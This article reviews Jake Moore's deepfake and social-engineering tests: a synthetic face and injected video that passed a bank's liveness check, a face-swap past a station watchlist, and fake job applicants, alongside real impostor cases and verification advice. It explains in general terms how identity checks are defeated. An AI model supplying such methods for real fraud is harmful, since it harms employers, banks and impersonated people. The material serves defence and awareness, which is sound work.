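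Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, which followed 19,341 university staff through 17 fake-email campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. But after allowing for those differences, the researchers estimated that a click, together with the training page that followed it, made the next click 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely. This may be because people became bolder when nothing bad happened. The effect largely disappeared when the training page appealed to emotion or gave clear instructions for reporting a suspicious email.

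These results do not support the idea that being fooled is a good lesson in itself. They give more support to Moore's talks, since a funny story about a cloned voice is a reminder and has the emotional pull that helped in the university study. But neither study measured what people learn from hearing about someone else's mistake, and the effect of a reminder presumably wears off.

The clearest benefit of Moore's tests is their effect on the people in charge. Harry's company added payment safeguards. Gault hired Moore to train his staff and deal with weak points in the agency's security. This supports Moore's claim that "physical break-ins make people think", though it also means that a successful attack won him work. After the voice test, Moore advised companies to have two employees approve as many transfers as possible. Under that rule, someone besides Sally would have had to approve the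 £250 request, however sure she was that she had heard her boss.

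## Fake faces, job interviews and proof of identity

In the voice-clone test, Moore impersonated someone the victim already knew. His talks since 2025 have mostly dealt with strangers, and with how a bank, a railway station or an employer can identify someone from a camera image.

Many banks open accounts online through eKYC (electronic "know your customer") checks. The customer typically photographs an identity document and looks into a phone camera, and software compares the two faces. Since a thief could hold up a photograph of someone else, banks add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, for example by asking for a blink or a turn of the head. An injection attack gets round this by replacing the camera's video with false video. The attacker doesn't need to hold anything up to the lens, so a check that looks for masks and printed photographs can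 miss the attack.

### Smart glasses, a bank and Tom Cruise

Moore presents three facial recognition tests in one talk. *Facing reality* (National Cyber Security Show, 2025), the listing for his 8 April 2025 appearance, already mentions all three. The bank test, at least, was therefore about a year old when WeLiveSecurity called the experiments recent in March 2026. A lawyer friend, "Amy", helped him avoid legal trouble and let him run her face through a public face search engine.

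In the first test, Moore wore smart glasses with a built-in camera, and facial recognition software identified the people he looked at. WeLiveSecurity describes him walking through a public space and getting names and social media profiles within seconds. Biometric Update's report of the San Francisco talk says he walked around his office while a colleague ran the software and passed the results back to him. He may have done both. The difference matters because colleagues, unlike passing strangers, can agree to take part, and because picking out a few known colleagues is much easier than naming a stranger. Neither account gives the number of people he looked at or how often the software got a name wrong.

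For the bank test, Moore generated the face of a person who does not exist, made a matching identity document, and injected a video that passed the liveness check. The bank opened an account. He immediately closed it and told the bank what he had done, and the bank has since blocked that method. This is the most convincing of the three results, because a real bank accepted an invented customer. But it was one bank, and the published accounts do not say how many others he tried. Because he closed the account immediately, it is also unknown whether the bank would have become suspicious once money started to move.

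Moore spoke to security staff at London's Waterloo Station about a controlled test and added himself to a facial recognition watchlist. He then walked through the monitored area while face-swap software put Tom Cruise's face over his own in the live video, and the system did not flag him. This test is easier to misunderstand because the 2025 listing's promise that he would "walk past the system undetected" makes it sound as if a wanted person could simply do the same at a station.

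He could not, at least not this way. Anyone standing in the station would have seen Jake Moore. The software removed his face from the video after the camera had captured it, so the system correctly found no match. To repeat this, a fugitive would need control of the station's video feed, and someone with that much access could probably just replace the live picture with an old recording. The test does show that the system accepted whatever video it received, which is a real weakness, but more in network security than in facial recognition.

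Human review would not necessarily catch such an attack. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* describes a British Transport Police pilot in which an officer reviews each match the software suggests before deciding whether to intervene. This gives passengers some protection from false alarms, but an officer who looks only at suggested matches will not see a person the software missed.

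Moore believes the market adopted facial recognition "a little bit too early". The bank test supports this view for online checks, but the station test adds little support. His advice is more moderate than the titles of his talks, since he tells organisations to stop relying on facial recognition alone.

### Jack and Jackie Morris

Moore got the idea for the job interviews from a headline about a company that had accidentally hired a North Korean cybercriminal. He told Cluley that he had tried face swapping a couple of years earlier, but it "looked so fake". When he tried again, the software was good enough.

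Moore gave his first fake applicant, "Jack Morris", an AI-generated face and used his own voice. Jack had supposedly taught for 14 years, as long as Moore had worked for the police, before moving into IT. Moore applied as Jack for a sales job at a large IT firm, with its chief executive's consent. Someone from human resources and an IT specialist interviewed him by video, then invited him back to give a presentation. A chatbot wrote the presentation, using the company's brand colours. Two IT staff watched it, and a few days later the company offered him the job at £38,000 a year.

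Moore's chief product officer was unimpressed, saying that anyone could swap a face and that Moore should try it as a woman. Moore spent another four or five months creating "Jackie Morris", an Asian woman, which meant changing his face, hair, build and voice live during the call. He gave Jackie an Instagram account with photographs of her, her fictional husband Jack and their dog on a beach. HRD reports that Jackie applied for a fixed-term marketing job at £30,000, was one of four people invited to interview from 262 applicants, and got the job after three rounds.

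HRD describes one of those rounds as Moore's AI persona talking to the company's own AI chatbot. Moore told Cluley that an avatar introduced the company for half an hour, followed by a questionnaire to check whether he had been listening. Neither step would expose a false face, so the round was less of a test than HRD's description suggests.

It is still unclear whether anyone at the second company had agreed to the test. Soar, a trade-show executive who retold The Times's report of the experiment, does not mention consent. Moore said he "tried everywhere" when he applied as Jackie in January, so he probably had not asked each company first.

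He also said that all those applications brought only a few interviews. National Cyber Security Show's *The Deepfake Interview* (2026) advertises that he passed a video interview under a false identity "Not once, but repeatedly". He got two job offers but has not said how many applications he sent, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

The fake face had little to do with beating most of the 261 rivals. Jackie's CV and online history got her onto a shortlist of four, and the face and voice had to convince a human interviewer only after that. Moore also used an AI program that listened to the questions and suggested answers. A real applicant with the same CV and the same hidden help might have got the job too. Moore set out to test whether the interviewers would notice the deepfake, and they did not. He turned both jobs down, so the experiment ended before any checks that the companies would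 have made between the offer and the first day of work.

### Real impostors

Checks after an offer do not always work. Sievers describes a company that interviewed an applicant, checked his background and verified his references. He started uploading malware as soon as his work laptop arrived. The company says it noticed within minutes, and that the damage was small because new employees had limited access. Another impostor, who had stolen an American's identity, passed several video interviews and the usual background check. He copied company data for four months before anyone noticed. After he was dismissed, his employer received demands for a six-figure ransom in cryptocurrency.

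The FBI had warned in 2022 that North Koreans were getting remote IT jobs in Western countries to raise money for their government. An employer who has never seen an applicant has no face to compare, so these workers do not always need a deepfake. Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, gives two reasons for using one anyway. One person can interview for the same job several times with different faces, and operatives who hide their real faces are less likely to be identified and put on wanted notices. At a Polish AI company, interviewers suspected that the same man was behind two deepfake candidates, partly because he was more confident the second time he heard the questions.

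It is much harder to say how common this is. *How a failed job interview reveals a troubling new trend* (Morse, 2025) cites a survey in which about 17% of hiring managers said they had met candidates using deepfakes in video interviews. The managers could report only the cases they noticed or suspected, and some of those may have been real candidates with poor cameras. Pindrop, an information security company, found that about 100 of 827 applications for one developer job came from fake identities, but a fake identity can be just a false name on a CV. A start-up founder told Fortune (2025) that about 95% of the résumés he received were from North Koreans posing as Americans, which may be true but doesn't show how common such applications are elsewhere.

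### Whether detection can keep up

Moore's argument for changing how companies verify people starts with the low cost of faking an identity. He paid $50 for the voice software and nothing for the first face swap, although he needed a fast graphics card. Unit 42 reported in 2025 that a researcher with no experience of image manipulation had used a five-year-old computer to make a synthetic identity for job interviews in 70 minutes. Almost anyone can now do a basic live face swap, but Moore, a specialist, needed several months to change his face, voice and build convincingly for Jackie.

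He also argues that people, especially in human resources, do not expect a deepfake, so they blame any oddities on a bad connection. His own interviews fit this, but surprise is only part of the problem. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* describes an interviewer, Rebholz, who knew the subject well. He noticed that the applicant had tried to keep the camera off, had skin that looked like plastic, and wore glasses that seemed to reflect a green screen. He still hesitated because he was afraid of rejecting a real person. Training people to spot fakes will not help much if they are too polite to act on what they see.

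The most disputable part of Moore's argument is that detection methods soon stop working. His best example is asking an applicant to pass a hand in front of their face, which Unit 42 considered the most effective way to disrupt a live deepfake in 2025. Moore told Cluley in 2026 that his software had failed this test a year before, but now froze on an earlier image when a hand came near, as if the connection had dropped.

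The trick still has some use despite this big change in one year. A picture that freezes every time a hand approaches the face is suspicious, and so is a refusal. Dawid Moczadło, co-founder of a data security company, twice asked a candidate to cover his face and ended the interview when the candidate ignored both requests. Moore said in San Francisco that deepfakes still struggled with fast movement, extreme lighting and side views.

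He has less evidence against detection software. He told HRD that he eventually fooled every tool he tested, but the article does not name the tools or state how many he tested or how many attempts each one took. "Eventually" is important because Moore could keep adjusting a fake until it passed, while an applicant in a live interview may have only one chance. In Rebholz's case, detection software confirmed that the video was fake. Moore is also milder in Biometric Update, where he accepts that the tools are improving but calls them imperfect and prone to false positives.

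None of this is an independent test of detectors, since Moore and Unit 42's researchers all work for security vendors. A fair trial would use live calls and report how many fakes a detector missed and how many real people it flagged. Neither Moore nor Unit 42 gives those figures. The study by Kemp and colleagues is independent, but it tested people rather than software, so it supports Moore's warning against trusting one's eyes but cannot show how quickly detectors go out of date. The evidence justifies his advice not to depend on a detector, though one may still be useful as an extra check.

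Moore doubts deepfake detectors but sees value in AI for defence. He called it "a fantastic vulnerability finder" and described the contest as AI fighting AI. These views are consistent. When AI finds a flaw in a program, an engineer can confirm and fix it, and the fix stays useful. An interviewer usually has no quick way to check a detector's "genuine" result.

### Proof that does not depend on a face

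Moore recommends getting proof of identity from somewhere other than the video. For job applicants, he told Cluley, that means a meeting, either in person or through a third party abroad. He heard the idea of using a third party, who would also check the applicant's documents, from a large retailer. This is good advice because a face swap works only on a screen, and someone holding a passport can examine it much more closely than an interviewer can through a webcam. An impostor could still send someone else to the meeting, so the company also has to check that the same person turns up for work.

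Unit 42 recommends more automation, including identity checks with built-in liveness detection. Moore's bank test is a good reason not to rely on those checks alone. Unit 42 also suggests checking whether an application comes through a service that hides its origin, and whether the phone number is a type of internet number that people often use to hide their identity. These checks take little effort, but honest applicants use such services too, so a match should lead to another question rather than a rejection.

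The potential harm to honest applicants deserves more attention than Moore gives it in his talks. Cluley suggested to him that nervous employers might reject people with unfamiliar accents, poor lighting or cheap webcams. Moore replied that at that point he would meet them in person. Not everyone with an artificial face is an impostor, either. Semafor's *AI avatars enter the job interview* (2026) reports on avatars that copy the applicant's own face and voice. Lana Kersanava, a recruiter in Sydney, has disqualified three candidates who used them, one after about five minutes. The Next Web adds that their unfailingly polished answers gave them away, and that all three had applied for English-speaking jobs. Some of them may have been hiding nervousness about their English rather than their identity. An employer can reasonably insist on speaking to the real person, but a well-prepared candidate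 could also sound too polished.

Moore's remedy is fairer than relying on an interviewer's suspicions if the employer applies it to every finalist. He accepts holding the first interview or two online, so a company like Jackie's would need to meet four people at most, and could meet only the one it wanted to hire. The employer should pay the train fare or the third party's fee, which is a small cost for a company but could be a large one for an applicant. Even this will be a nuisance for some small companies that hire around the world, but it will cost them less than sending a laptop to a criminal.

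Companies have better options when they already know the person. Moore recommends calling a number they already trust and using passkeys, which replace passwords with login credentials stored on a person's own device. He also suggests checking whether the device, location and behaviour are the usual ones. A passkey can show that the person on a call has the chief executive's device, but not whether a new applicant's name is real. Phone calls have a similar limit because applicants supply their own numbers. Even a trusted number can fail after a SIM swap, as in Moore's own voice-clone test, so he recommends combining several signals.

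Moore's next project concerns deepfake calls that imitate people the victim already knows. In San Francisco in March 2026 he said he was researching such calls and that "it can really fool people". He told HRD in June that someone who looked and sounded like a chief executive on a video call could probably get an employee to follow instructions, and that he did not think many people knew about this threat. He does not seem to have published results yet. Sievers's August article, the most recent detailed account of Moore's experiments, is still about the job interviews.

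Security staff, at least, know about it by now. The Arup fraud was more than two years old when he said this, and the Gartner survey that Kobie reported in September led to calls for stronger verification. In November, *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (Markovic, 2026) reported that three men were accused of using deepfakes of chief executives and law firm attorneys to trick employees into wiring more than $129 million. If the allegations are true, the scheme used a familiar face and a lawyer to support the story, much like the $35 million voice-clone fraud of 2020. An employee who gets such a call can still follow Moore's 2019 advice and ring back on a known number.
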